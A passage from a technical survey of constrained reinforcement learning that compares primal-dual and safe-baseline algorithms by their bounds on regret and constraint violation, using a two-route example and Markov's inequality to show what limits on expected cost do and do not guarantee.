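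This is the excess in the optimistic model. The true excess also includes the gap between true and optimistic costs, which adds up to order $H^2\sqrt{S\mathcal N A K}$, as in the proof for OptCMDP. OptCMDP's linear program keeps $\tilde J_k \le \tau$ in every episode, whereas the primal-dual proof bounds only the sum of the differences $\tilde J_k - \tau$ over episodes.

A larger step would tighten this bound, but it would loosen the one on regret. Suppose for simplicity that the learner knows the model. Since $\pi_k$ is the best policy at price $\lambda_k$, it scores at least as well as $\pi^*$, and so

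$$J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k) \le -\lambda_k \bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - \tau\bigr).$$

Squaring the dual variable update and summing over episodes shows that the right-hand sides total at most $\eta H^2 K/2$. A step size $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt K$ balances the two bounds, since one grows with $\eta$ and the other with $1/\eta$.

### Where the Slater gap enters

Something has to stop the price from rising for ever. Suppose some policy $\bar\pi$ has expected cost $\tau - \gamma$, so that the Slater gap is $\gamma > 0$. The policy $\pi_k$ scores at least as well as $\bar\pi$ at price $\lambda_k$, which gives

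$$J_c(\pi_k) - \tau \;\le\; \frac{J_r(\pi_k) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\lambda_k} - \gamma \;\le\; \frac{H}{\lambda_k} - \gamma.$$

When the dual variable exceeds $H/\gamma$, the right-hand side is negative, so the learner chooses a policy under the limit and the dual variable falls. It can overshoot $H/\gamma$ by at most one step, so signed violation is at most about $H/(\gamma\eta)$.

This short argument works for a learner that finds the best policy at each price. OptPrimalDual-CMDP only takes a small step towards it, and its cap breaks the cancellation of intermediate prices. Efroni and colleagues therefore use a different argument for both algorithms. They show that, for every fixed price $\lambda$ between 0 and $\rho$,

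$$\text{Regret}(K) + \lambda \cdot \text{Signed}(K) \le \epsilon_K,$$

where $\epsilon_K$ is of order $\sqrt K$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ bounds the regret. For violation they set $\lambda = \rho$, but regret can be negative, since each unit of excess cost can buy up to $\lambda^*$ units of extra reward. If signed violation is positive, regret is therefore at least $-\lambda^* \cdot \text{Signed}(K)$, which leaves

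$$(\rho - \lambda^*) \cdot \text{Signed}(K) \le \epsilon_K.$$

The learner needs a value of $\rho$ that is safely above $\lambda^*$, and the Slater gap supplies one. At the price $\lambda^*$, no policy scores more than $J_r(\pi^*)$. The policy $\bar\pi$ scores $J_r(\bar\pi) + \lambda^*\gamma$, and therefore

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi)}{\gamma} \le \frac{H}{\gamma}.$$

Efroni and colleagues set $\rho$ equal to the middle expression, which appears too small by a factor of two because the theorem they apply requires $\rho \ge 2\lambda^*$. In the two-route example, the middle expression is exactly $\lambda^* = 1$. With the multiplier capped at 1, the fast route never scores worse than the slow one, so a learner that knows the model and begins by choosing between the routes at random never shifts probability towards the slow route. Its expected cost stays at 5 or more and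 its signed violation grows by at least 4 per episode, which doubling the cap prevents.

A small Slater gap loosens the regret bounds. In the earlier example with 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and three possible next states, the estimation errors contribute about $1{,}550\sqrt K$ to the bounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the gap is 0.1, $\rho$ can be as large as 100, which adds $1{,}000\sqrt K$ to the regret bound of OptDual-CMDP and about $10{,}000\sqrt K$ to that of OptPrimalDual-CMDP. Both algorithms also take $\rho$ as an input, so the designer has to know something about the gap before learning starts, whereas OptCMDP doesn't need a gap.

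### Large state spaces

The bounds so far grow with the number of states, which makes them useless when that number is huge or infinite. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, replace the table of transition probabilities by a linear model,

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \langle \psi(s,a,s'),\, \theta_h \rangle,$$

in which the learner knows the feature vector $\psi$ and has to estimate the weights $\theta_h$. Rewards and costs are linear in a second set of known features. If each feature vector has at most $d$ entries, the learner estimates on the order of $d$ numbers per step, whatever the number of states.

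OPDOP has the same parts as OptPrimalDual-CMDP. It first mixes a small share of the uniform policy into the previous policy, which keeps every action's probability above zero. It then shifts probability by the exponential rule, plays the episode and updates the dual variable, which is capped at $2H/\gamma$. Finally, it fits the weights to all past data by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

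Regret and violation are both at most of order $dH^3\sqrt K$ with high probability. This rate is good only if a few features describe the environment well. A tabular environment also fits the linear model, with one feature for each combination of state, action and next state, but then $d = S^2A$. In the example above, $d$ is 1,600, and the bound is about a thousand times larger than the estimation term for OptDual-CMDP.

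The "safe exploration" in the title refers to this bound on signed violation. Ding and colleagues argue that a learner without prior information about the constraint cannot satisfy it in every episode, because the learner observes costs only after choosing a policy.

### Error cancellation and oscillation

The learner from the first section alternates between expected costs of 2 and 0, so it has a strong violation of $K/2$ but no lasting signed violation. It would move the price up and down by $\eta$ forever. The argument above does not rule this out, and primal-dual algorithms do behave similarly.

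In the two-route example, suppose the learner knows the model, chooses the best route at each price, as OptDual-CMDP does, and uses a step size of 0.0001 for a million episodes. While the price is below 1, the learner takes the fast route, at an expected cost of 10, and each such episode raises the price by 0.0009. The price passes 1 after 1,112 episodes. The learner then switches to the slow route, which lowers the price by 0.0001 per episode, until the fast route is again the best at the current price. From then on, the learner takes the fast route in one episode out of ten.

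The algorithm's signed violation is about 10,000, which equals the final dual variable divided by the step size. Almost all of it accumulates during the dual variable's initial climb. The strong violation is about 909,000, because every tenth episode after the climb adds 9. A smaller step size would lengthen the climb but not change the later pattern.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP changes its policy gradually, but it can also overshoot. While expected cost is above the limit, the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising, even after it has passed $\lambda^*$ and the policy has begun to reduce the cost. The multiplier is still too high when the cost reaches the limit, so the policy reduces the cost further than it needs to. The multiplier then falls below $\lambda^*$ before the cost has risen back to the limit, and the cycle starts again. Efroni and colleagues believed that their weaker bound reflected the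 optimisation method itself and not just their analysis.

Müller and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions, five steps per episode and one constraint. They drew the rewards at random and made the constraint conflict with them, because with independent draws a policy can usually satisfy the constraint without giving up much reward. The learner did not know the transitions. They ran OptPrimalDual-CMDP and OptDual-CMDP for 4,000 episodes with six step sizes between 0.05 and 0.2, repeated each setting five times and reported the best setting for each algorithm. They also tested regularised versions with the same number of settings. These versions add a reward for randomness in the policy and a term that pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero.

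The original primal-dual algorithm broke the constraint throughout the run, in swings that did not shrink. Larger step sizes made the swings faster but not smaller. The regularised version damped them and settled on a policy close to the optimum. However, the original algorithms did better when measured by signed sums. Their signed regret was sometimes negative because their policies were unsafe and earned more than $\pi^*$ on average.

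Müller and colleagues conclude that strong regret and strong violation grow linearly for the original algorithms. This is partly an extrapolation from persistent swings in the individual policies, since they acknowledge that the strong sums themselves may look sublinear over 4,000 episodes. They also built the test problem to produce a conflict, so it is weak evidence of how often such swings occur elsewhere. But simple arithmetic for the two-route learner shows that linear growth is possible. Optimism is unlikely to be the main cause of the swings in the experiment, because the exploration bonus was only $0.08/\sqrt n$ after $n$ visits. The cost interval of Efroni and colleagues would be about 75 times as wide for a problem of this size, with $\delta = 0.05$.

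### The average policy and the policies played

A bound on signed violation does guarantee something about a single policy. Suppose that, after learning, someone draws one of the $K$ policies at random at the start of each new episode and follows it to the end. The expected cost of this mixture is the average of the individual expected costs:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}) = \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K J_c(\pi_k) = \tau + \frac{\text{Signed}(K)}{K}.$$

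If signed violation grows as $\sqrt K$, the mixture's excess over the limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. An ordinary policy can achieve the same excess, but finding it requires averaging the occupancy measures. Averaging the action probabilities in each state generally gives a policy with a different cost.

This shows which policy to use after training, which may be all that matters if the training took place in a simulator. It doesn't show a hospital or a factory how the learner behaved during training. Müller and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next. The average also doesn't describe the last policy, which a practitioner would naturally keep. In the two-route example, the last policy always takes either the fast route, with an expected cost of 10, or the slow one, with an expected cost of 0.

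The mixture of the two-route learner's policies, leaving out the initial climb, takes the fast route with probability 0.1, which is the solution of the linear program. If the learner had played this mixture in every episode, its strong violation would have been zero instead of 0.9 per episode. One trajectory in ten would still have had a cost of 10, so the fraction of trajectories over a threshold of $b = 1$ would have been the same. Strong violation differs because it counts the learner's scheduled switching between routes across episodes, but not the mixture's random choice of route within a policy.

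### Rates in 2026

For finite state spaces, the signed bounds have reached the best possible order. In the algorithm of Liu, Li and Yang, the errors from learning the transitions add only about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ to regret and to signed violation, which matches the lower bound on regret for problems without constraints. In each episode, the algorithm runs many rounds of Lagrange multiplier and policy updates inside its current model and plays a mixture of the resulting policies, so the oscillations don't occur in the environment. The number of rounds is of order $H^4/\varepsilon^4$, which is 160,000 for $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

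The rate from the previous section, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, is for what they call relaxed feasibility, in which the returned policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. The learner plans with a limit of $\tau + \varepsilon/2$, so even its intended cost may be over the true limit throughout learning. Under strict feasibility, the returned policy must respect $\tau$ exactly, and the number of episodes rises to about

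$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2}.$$

The extra factor comes from planning with a tighter limit, $\tau - \Delta$. Mixing $\pi^*$ with the Slater policy $\bar\pi$ in the proportion $\Delta/\gamma$ lowers expected cost by $\Delta$ and loses at most $H\Delta/\gamma$ in reward. To keep this loss to at most $\varepsilon/2$, the margin can be no larger than $\Delta = \gamma\varepsilon/(2H)$. The learner then has to learn costs to within that margin, and replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\Delta$ in the relaxed rate gives the strict rate, up to a constant.

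In the 20-state example, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a Slater gap of 0.1, the strict rate gives 3.2 billion episodes, compared with 320,000 for the relaxed one. A better algorithm can't avoid this in general, since Liu, Li and Yang show that the strict rate matches a lower bound for learners that can sample any state and action at will. The zero-violation guarantee applies to the policy the algorithm returns at the end, which is again a mixture over all episodes. The policies it plays while learning may exceed the limit.

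*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends primal-dual learning to environments where a linear model with few features exists but the learner has to discover the features from data. This requires trying actions that the current policy would avoid, so in round $k$ the learner takes random actions with probability $k^{-p}$, for some $p \ge 0$ that the designer chooses.

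As a result, the policy that the algorithm computes differs from the one it executes. For the computed policies, regret and signed violation grow as $K^{1/2+p}$. Executing the random actions adds a term of order $K^{1-p}$. With $p = 0$, the bound for the computed policies is of order $\sqrt K$, but the learner explores at random in every round, so the added term is linear in $K$. The bound for the executed policies is best at $p = 1/4$, where both terms are of order $K^{3/4}$. Halving the bound on average violation then takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many under a $\sqrt K$ bound.

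Zhou and colleagues state that their guarantees do not imply safety in each episode. Even the bound for executed policies does not count everything that happens during data collection. The theory assumes that the learner can obtain a state as if it had been following its current policy for a while, but in practice it would have to start from the beginning and follow the policy to get there.

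## Can the limit hold in every episode of learning?

A learner without prior information about its environment can't be guaranteed to respect the limit even in its first episode. Suppose the fast and slow routes in the earlier example are unlabeled and the limit is again 1. If the learner takes the left route with probability $p$, its expected cost is $10p$ if that route is fast and $10(1-p)$ if it is slow. Whatever $p$ is, at least one of these costs is 5 or more, which exceeds the limit.

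Some researchers therefore accept violations during learning but try to keep strong violation small, mainly by stopping primal-dual algorithms from oscillating. Others assume the learner starts with a policy known to be safe. Under that assumption, expected cost can stay within the limit in every episode, with high probability.

### Damping the swings

Primal-dual algorithms swing because, as in the two-route example, very different policies can be equally good at the optimal multiplier. In their regularised version, Müller and colleagues break this tie by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

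$$L_\omega(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\bigl(J_c(\pi)-\tau\bigr) + \omega\Bigl(\text{Ent}(\pi) + \tfrac12\lambda^2\Bigr).$$

Here $\text{Ent}(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\omega$ is a small positive weight. With the entropy term, a single policy is best at each value of $\lambda$, and it changes gradually as $\lambda$ changes. The other term pulls the multiplier towards zero, so that the update becomes

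$$\lambda_{k+1} = (1-\eta\omega)\,\lambda_k + \eta\,(\tilde J_k - \tau),$$

kept between zero and a cap. If the learner knows the model, each update shrinks a measure of the distance to the solution by the factor $1-\eta\omega$, apart from a small error due to the step size. The individual policies therefore approach the solution, and not only their average. This property is last-iterate convergence.

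However, the regularised game has a slightly different solution from the CMDP. The opponent's best multiplier satisfies $J_c(\pi) - \tau = \omega\lambda$, so the solution exceeds the limit by $\omega\lambda$. Müller and colleagues choose $\omega = K^{-1/7}$, which is about 0.14 for a million episodes. In the two-route example, a learner that played the regularised solution from the start would exceed the limit by about 0.14 in every episode, giving a strong violation of about 143,000, compared with 909,000 for the learner that switches between routes.

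Müller and colleagues also let the cap on the multiplier grow as $K^{1/14}$ to handle several constraints. The excess per episode can then be of order $K^{-1/7} \cdot K^{1/14} = K^{-1/14}$, which adds up to $K^{13/14}$ over the $K$ episodes. This is the $K^{0.93}$ in their theorem, which gives the first sublinear bound on strong regret and strong violation for a primal-dual algorithm. This rate is very slow, since halving the bound on average violation takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. They think a tighter analysis may be possible. They tuned the parameters by hand in their experiments because the theorem's values show a benefit only after many episodes.

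They also describe how to turn approximate safety into strict safety in most episodes. If strong violation is at most $K^\alpha$, the learner can plan with a limit lowered by $K^{(\alpha-1)/2}$. An episode then breaks the true limit only if it exceeds the lowered one by more than that amount, which can happen in at most $K^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ episodes. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 episodes in a million for $\alpha = 1/2$ and 610,000 for $\alpha = 13/14$.

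Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* that their algorithm converges to optimal policies and reaches any target accuracy within a polynomial number of episodes. Zuo and colleagues list its bounds on strong regret and violation as $K^{6/7}$. At that rate, halving the bound on average regret or violation per episode takes 128 times as many episodes.

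A quadratic penalty on violation can also break the tie between policies, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. In the two-route example with $\lambda = 1$, a policy whose expected cost differs from the limit by a small amount $x$ then scores $1 - \beta x^2/2$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The best choice is $x = 0$, which is exactly the linear program's solution, without the excess of $\omega\lambda$. Their motive is deployment, where they warn that the one policy drawn from a mixture may violate the limit significantly, because the mixture's guarantee holds only on average over the draw. But their theorem covers only the final policy, after about $1/\varepsilon^6$ policy-gradient evaluations, and does not limit violation before then.

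### A multiplier with two values

CPD-PO, the algorithm in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reaches $\sqrt K$ for both strong sums without a linear program. After each episode, the learner optimistically estimates the expected cost of the policy it has just played. It sets the multiplier $\lambda_k$ to $0$ if the estimate is within the limit and to $(H+1)/\gamma$ if not, where $\gamma$ is the Slater gap. Unlike gradual adjustments, these jumps change the learner's effective reward abruptly, so CPD-PO takes its policy update from a method for problems in which an adversary may change the rewards in every episode.

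The reason this works is easiest to see for a learner that knows the model. The update method guarantees that

$$\sum_{k=1}^K \Bigl[ J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k) + \lambda_k\bigl(J_c(\pi_k)-\tau\bigr) \Bigr] \le R_K,$$

with $R_K$ of order $\sqrt K$. If $\pi_k$ respects the limit, then $\lambda_k = 0$ and the term is not negative, because no safe policy earns more than $\pi^*$. If $\pi_k$ is over the limit by $x$, it can earn at most $\lambda^* x \le Hx/\gamma$ more than $\pi^*$, but it pays a penalty of $(H+1)x/\gamma$. The term is then at least $x/\gamma$. With no negative terms in the sum, nothing can cancel, and strong violation is at most $\gamma R_K$.

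The learner needs to know $\gamma$ to set the penalty. OMDPD, the algorithm in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025), achieves the same $\sqrt K$ rates without requiring a Slater gap, even if an adversary chooses both the rewards and the costs. If the reward function is fixed and the learner has a perfect simulator of the transitions, OMDPD's regret does not grow with $K$.

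CPD-PO and OMDPD thus match the rate of OptCMDP. But Zuo and colleagues point out that both algorithms' convergence guarantees are for averages of the policies, so these guarantees don't show that the last policy is safe.

### A margin that shrinks

A learner can also aim below the limit, by planning with $\tau - \Delta_k$ instead of $\tau$ and letting the margin $\Delta_k$ shrink as it learns. Liu and colleagues, in their 2021 paper, use such a margin in OptPess-PrimalDual. This algorithm is for a learner that knows how low a cost some policy can achieve, but not which policy achieves it. It still lowers its cost estimates by their uncertainty, so the only pessimism is in the margin. With a step size of 1 for the multiplier, the cancellation argument for primal-dual algorithms gives

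$$\text{Signed}(K) \;\le\; \text{estimation errors} + \lambda_{K+1} - \sum_{k=1}^K \Delta_k.$$

The estimation errors and the final multiplier both grow as about $\sqrt K$. Liu and colleagues add a margin that shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$, so its total over $K$ episodes is also of order $\sqrt K$, and they make it large enough to cancel both terms. Only a constant remains, so signed violation stays bounded however many episodes are run, and regret is still of order $\sqrt K$.

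The constant is large because the margin at first exceeds the Slater gap, and while it does, no policy can meet the lowered limit. Ignoring constant factors, this phase lasts about $H^4S^3A/\gamma^2$ episodes times a logarithm. In the earlier example with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about 11 billion episodes for a gap of 1.

A margin can cover the total error without covering the error in each episode. Suppose the error is 0.2 in every odd episode and 0 in every even one, and the margin is always 0.1. After every second episode, the total margin equals the total error, so signed violation is zero. But every odd episode exceeds the limit by 0.1, so strong violation reaches 50,000 after a million episodes. Strong violation stays bounded only if the margin is at least as large as the error in almost every episode.

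FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, meets this stricter condition. It combines a shrinking margin with the regularisation of Müller and colleagues, because a swing could otherwise break through the margin. Let $\Phi_k$ be the distance measure between the current policy and multiplier and the regularised solution. Once the margin is at most half the Slater gap, the excess in episode $k$ is at most

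$$\max\Bigl\{0,\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_k} + \frac{4H}{\gamma}\,\omega_k - \Delta_k\Bigr\}.$$

Zuo and colleagues split the positive terms into four parts. The effect of the starting point fades as $k^{-1/2}$ and the error of the optimisation steps as $k^{-1/3}$. The statistical error and the bias from regularisation fade most slowly, both as $k^{-1/6}$, so the margin must not shrink faster than that. Zuo and colleagues let the margin shrink at that rate, with a constant and a logarithmic factor large enough to cover these two parts.

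For example, if the error in episode $k$ is $5k^{-1/3}$ and the margin is $k^{-1/6}$, the error exceeds the margin until episode 15,625 and is smaller after that. Strong violation grows to about 940 and then stops growing. FlexDOME's bound is also constant, apart from logarithmic factors.

A margin of $\Delta_k$ can reduce reward by up to $H\Delta_k/\gamma$ per episode. When the margin shrinks as $k^{-1/6}$, these losses can add up to order $K^{5/6}$ over $K$ episodes. For a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for a $\sqrt K$ bound. Zuo and colleagues argue that no other choice of schedules would give their method a $\sqrt K$ bound.

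| Algorithm | Strong regret | Strong violation | Growth in $K$ that halves average violation | Last policy converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised primal-dual (Müller and colleagues) | $K^{13/14}$ | $K^{13/14}$ | 16,384 times | yes |
| Uniform-PAC (Kitamura and colleagues) | $K^{6/7}$ | $K^{6/7}$ | 128 times | yes |
| CPD-PO | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | 4 times | not shown |
| OMDPD | $\sqrt K$ | $\sqrt K$ | 4 times | not shown |
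| FlexDOME | $K^{5/6}$ | near-constant | about 2 times | yes |

A "near-constant" bound grows slowly but can still be large. The margin in FlexDOME's theorem is $3.6\sqrt{H^3 C_B}\,k^{-1/6}$ times a logarithmic factor, where $C_B$ depends on the size of the problem. Even with $C_B = 1$ and no logarithmic factor, ten-step episodes give a margin of about 11 after a million episodes, although no policy can have a cost above 10. With a limit of 1, the margin drops below the limit only after about two trillion episodes. Until then, the proof allows the maximum violation in every episode. In practice, the multiplier would probably stay at its cap, and the learner would be very cautious and earn little reward.

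In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$. They averaged five runs on randomly generated CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, in which reward and constraint conflict. FlexDOME kept violation near zero, while the basic primal-dual algorithm and the uniform-PAC algorithm oscillated and accumulated violation when the limit was random. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME had somewhat higher regret than the uniform-PAC algorithm. Removing the regularisation brought back severe oscillations. The results support combining the margin with regularisation, but the theorem does not cover a margin this small.

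### Starting from a safe policy

None of these algorithms keeps the early episodes within the limit. To do that, an algorithm needs the designer to supply a policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below $\tau$. The gap $\gamma_0 = \tau - c^0$ may be much smaller than $\gamma$, the largest gap that any policy achieves. The policy $\pi^0$ may also earn very little reward. Bura and colleagues note that it can't explore on its own, since it may never visit large parts of the environment.

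Liu and colleagues' other algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses $\pi^0$ as a fallback. At the start of each episode it inflates the estimated costs:

$$\bar c = \hat c + (1 + HS)\sqrt{\frac{Z}{n}}, \qquad Z = \ln\frac{16\,S^2AHK}{\delta},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits as before. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The $HS$ covers errors in the transition probabilities, since each of $S$ probabilities may be wrong and each error may change the later cost by up to $H$. Let $\bar J(\pi)$ be the expected cost of a policy under these inflated costs and the estimated transitions. The learner then follows a simple rule:

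- If $\bar J(\pi^0)$ is at least $(\tau + c^0)/2$, it plays $\pi^0$.
- Otherwise, it considers every policy with $\bar J(\pi) \le \tau$ and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward. A linear program with $SAH$ unknowns finds it.

If all confidence intervals contain the true values, $\bar J(\pi)$ is at least the true expected cost of every policy $\pi$. The linear program chooses only policies with $\bar J(\pi) \le \tau$, so any policy it chooses is within the limit. In the early episodes even $\bar J(\pi^0)$ exceeds $\tau$, and the learner plays $\pi^0$ only because the designer has guaranteed that it is safe. The learner switches to the linear program once $\bar J(\pi^0)$ falls to the midpoint between $c^0$ and $\tau$, which leaves room to mix in other policies.

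The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy played has expected cost at most $\tau$, and regret is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{H^3}{\gamma_0}\sqrt{S^3AK} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{\min\{\gamma_0,\gamma_0^2\}}\right).$$

The factor $1/\gamma_0$ in the leading term comes from the learner's pessimism about costs. Because the learner inflates its cost estimates, the best policy $\pi^*$ may appear to exceed the limit $\tau$ by some amount $w$. The learner can bring the apparent cost back to $\tau$ by mixing in $\pi^0$ with a probability of at most $2w/\gamma_0$, and this loses at most $2Hw/\gamma_0$ in reward. Liu and colleagues enlarge the reward bonus by a matching amount, so that the mixture's estimated reward is at least the true reward of $\pi^*$. The learner therefore keeps exploring, and its regret is at most of the order of the total bonus.

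The other term comes from the episodes spent on $\pi^0$. For a gap of at most 1, their number is of order $H^4S^3A/\gamma_0^2$, and each may lose up to $H$. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and a gap of 1, that is 320 million episodes. A direct calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose the run lasts a billion episodes with $\delta = 0.05$, and $\pi^0$ follows the same path every time at zero cost, which is the most favourable case. After $n$ episodes the inflated cost of $\pi^0$ is about $12{,}100/\sqrt n$, which falls below the halfway point of 0.5 after about 585 million episodes. Until then the learner tries no other policy.

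### Less waiting

Bura and colleagues saw this when they implemented OptPess-LP. Its regret grew linearly for a long time because it played the safe policy for long stretches, and they call its performance "singularly bad". Their own algorithm, DOPE, also inflates the costs, but its intervals are narrower for improbable next states. Like OptCMDP, it is optimistic about transitions, choosing the policy and transition probabilities that together give the best objective value.

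This second kind of optimism could undermine safety, because the policy meets the limit in a favourable model but may not in the true one. The inflated costs have to cover the difference. Bura and colleagues show that moving from the chosen model to the true one raises expected cost by at most the part of the penalty that accounts for transitions. With probability at least $1-5\delta$, every policy DOPE plays is safe, and regret is at most of order $SH^3\sqrt{AK}/\gamma_0$, which is smaller than for OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt S$. DOPE plays the safe policy for a fixed number of episodes of order $S^2AH^4/\gamma_0^2$, which in the example is 16 million instead of 320 million.

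In the experiments, the safe starting policy was the best policy for a limit one-fifth of the true one. One test problem had three states in a circle, six steps and a limit of 3, and another was the media-streaming problem on which OptCMDP exceeded the limit. Over 20 runs, DOPE and OptPess-LP both had zero violation. DOPE's regret settled into square-root growth, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly in the streaming problem. A less cautious starting policy lowered DOPE's regret slightly.

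All these algorithms solve a program whose size grows with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to single-constraint problems in which a linear model with $d$ known features describes the environment. The best earlier algorithm for this setting allowed violation of order $\sqrt K$ and needed computation of order $K^H$, which is $10^{30}$ for a thousand ten-step episodes.

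Their algorithm plays the safe policy only in episodes where its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain compared with the gap. In a simplified problem with one step per episode, they prove that the number of such episodes grows only with the logarithm of $K$. Each time the learner plays the safe policy, it gains data on the actions the policy uses, so the uncertainty cannot stay high for long. In the other episodes, the learner gives higher probability to actions with a better weighted combination of optimistic reward and pessimistic cost. It finds the weight by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible weights, so the computation doesn't depend on the number of states. Regret is of order $d^{5/2}H^4\sqrt K/\gamma_0$.

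### Looking for a better safe policy

The factor $1/\gamma_0$ is a problem when the designer's policy is only just safe, because a gap of 0.01 makes the leading term 100 times larger than a gap of 1 does. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* shows how to reduce this factor in a setting where an adversary may change the rewards in every episode but the costs come from a fixed distribution.

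The method builds on S-OPS, an algorithm from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024). S-OPS does not wait until a promising policy has proved safe. It computes an upper bound $w$ on that policy's expected cost and, if $w$ is above $\tau$, flips a coin at the start of the episode. It plays the known safe policy with probability

$$\frac{w - \tau}{w - c^0}$$

and the promising policy otherwise, in either case for the whole episode. The expected cost over the coin flip is then at most $\tau$. The promising policy may be unsafe on its own, but the learner can gather data on it from the beginning.

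MA-OPS, the 2026 algorithm, first uses such coin flips to search for a policy with a larger gap. In each round it computes an optimistic estimate of the largest possible gap $\gamma$, finds a policy that seems to achieve it, and computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's gap. It stops when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, which guarantees that the policy's gap is at least $\gamma/2$. It then runs S-OPS with this policy as the fallback. The search takes on the order of $S^2AH^4/(\gamma_0\gamma)$ episodes, all of which respect the limit on expected cost. For $\gamma_0 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$ in the usual example, that is 160 million episodes, ignoring constants, which is a tenth of DOPE's waiting time.

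In terms of $K$ and the two gaps, regret falls from $\sqrt K/\gamma_0$ to

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{\gamma_0\gamma},$$

and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm with this safety guarantee can do better, up to logarithms. The argument for $\sqrt K/\gamma$ is short. Suppose the action with the highest reward has an expected cost of either exactly $\tau$ or $\tau + 1/\sqrt K$. Noisy data from $K$ episodes can't reliably separate the two cases. To be safe in the worse case, the learner has to give a probability of about $1/(\gamma\sqrt K)$ to less rewarding actions in every episode. If the better case is true, this caution was unnecessary, and it has cost about $\sqrt K/\gamma$ in total. The rewards in this argument never change, so it seems to apply without an adversary as well. That would settle a question that Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues left open in 2025, whether an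 algorithm can avoid the factor for the gap.

The 2024 paper also has an algorithm for a designer who has no safe policy. It learns one, but breaks the limit while learning. Its strong violation is of order $1/\gamma^4$, whatever the length of the run, and its regret is of order $\sqrt K$. Like FlexDOME, it keeps strong violation nearly constant, and its regret grows more slowly than FlexDOME's. But that is ordinary regret, not strong regret, and Zuo and colleagues note that the algorithm's convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

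### The phrase "zero violation"

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* lists three guarantees that the literature calls "hard constraints": sublinear strong violation, constant strong violation, and a limit that holds in every episode. A reader who sees the phrase in an abstract can't tell which of these the theorem proves.

OptPess-LP, DOPE and MA-OPS have the strongest of the three guarantees. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy they play has expected cost at most $\tau$, so no safe episode has to make up for an unsafe one. But if the confidence intervals fail at some point, the guarantee doesn't cover the episodes that follow.

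Papers call this "zero violation", "episode-wise safety" or "hard constraints", but the limit is on the mean cost, so individual episodes can still exceed it. Bura and colleagues also calculate violation in their experiments from each policy's true expected cost, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit even where their plots show a flat line at zero.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues contrast their limit on a whole episode with stricter limits on every step. They give the example of a drone that may use a lot of energy for a short time but must not empty its battery. This is a good reason to limit the total instead of each step, but a limit on average consumption still allows the battery to run out on some flights.

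S-OPS makes this explicit by flipping a coin between a safe policy and a promising one. If the slow route is the safe policy and the fast route is the promising one, the formula gives the slow route a probability of 0.9. Over a million episodes, the learner has zero violation by the theorem's definition, but about 100,000 of its trajectories have a cost of ten times the limit.

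## What does a limit on expected cost say about actual trajectories?

In the coin-flip example, one trajectory in ten costs ten times the limit. No policy with an expected cost of at most 1 can reach a cost of 10 more often, because those trajectories alone would push its mean above 1. A limit on expected cost therefore restricts how often trajectories reach a high cost, but only loosely, and it doesn't restrict how often they reach the limit itself.

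### One trajectory under one policy

Take a fixed policy $\pi$ with an expected cost of at most $\tau$, and a threshold $b$. Trajectories that cost $b$ or more contribute at least $b$ times their probability to the mean. The others contribute at least zero, since costs are never negative. This gives

$$b \cdot \Pr\nolimits_\pi(C \ge b) \;\le\; J_c(\pi) \;\le\; \tau, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \Pr\nolimits_\pi(C > b) \;\le\; \frac{\tau}{b},$$

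which is Markov's inequality. With $\tau = 1$, at most half of a policy's trajectories can exceed 2, and at most a fifth can exceed 5.

The mean alone supports no better bound. For any $b$ between $\tau$ and $H$, a policy that costs $b$ with probability $\tau/b$ and otherwise nothing has mean $\tau$, and it reaches $b$ exactly as often as the inequality allows. A cost of exactly $b$ does not count as exceeding $b$, but a slightly higher cost with a slightly lower probability does, so the exceedance probability can come as close to $\tau/b$ as one likes. (Whole-number costs help a little. If every step costs 0 or 1, a trajectory has to cost at least 6 to exceed 5, and the bound falls from a fifth to a sixth.)

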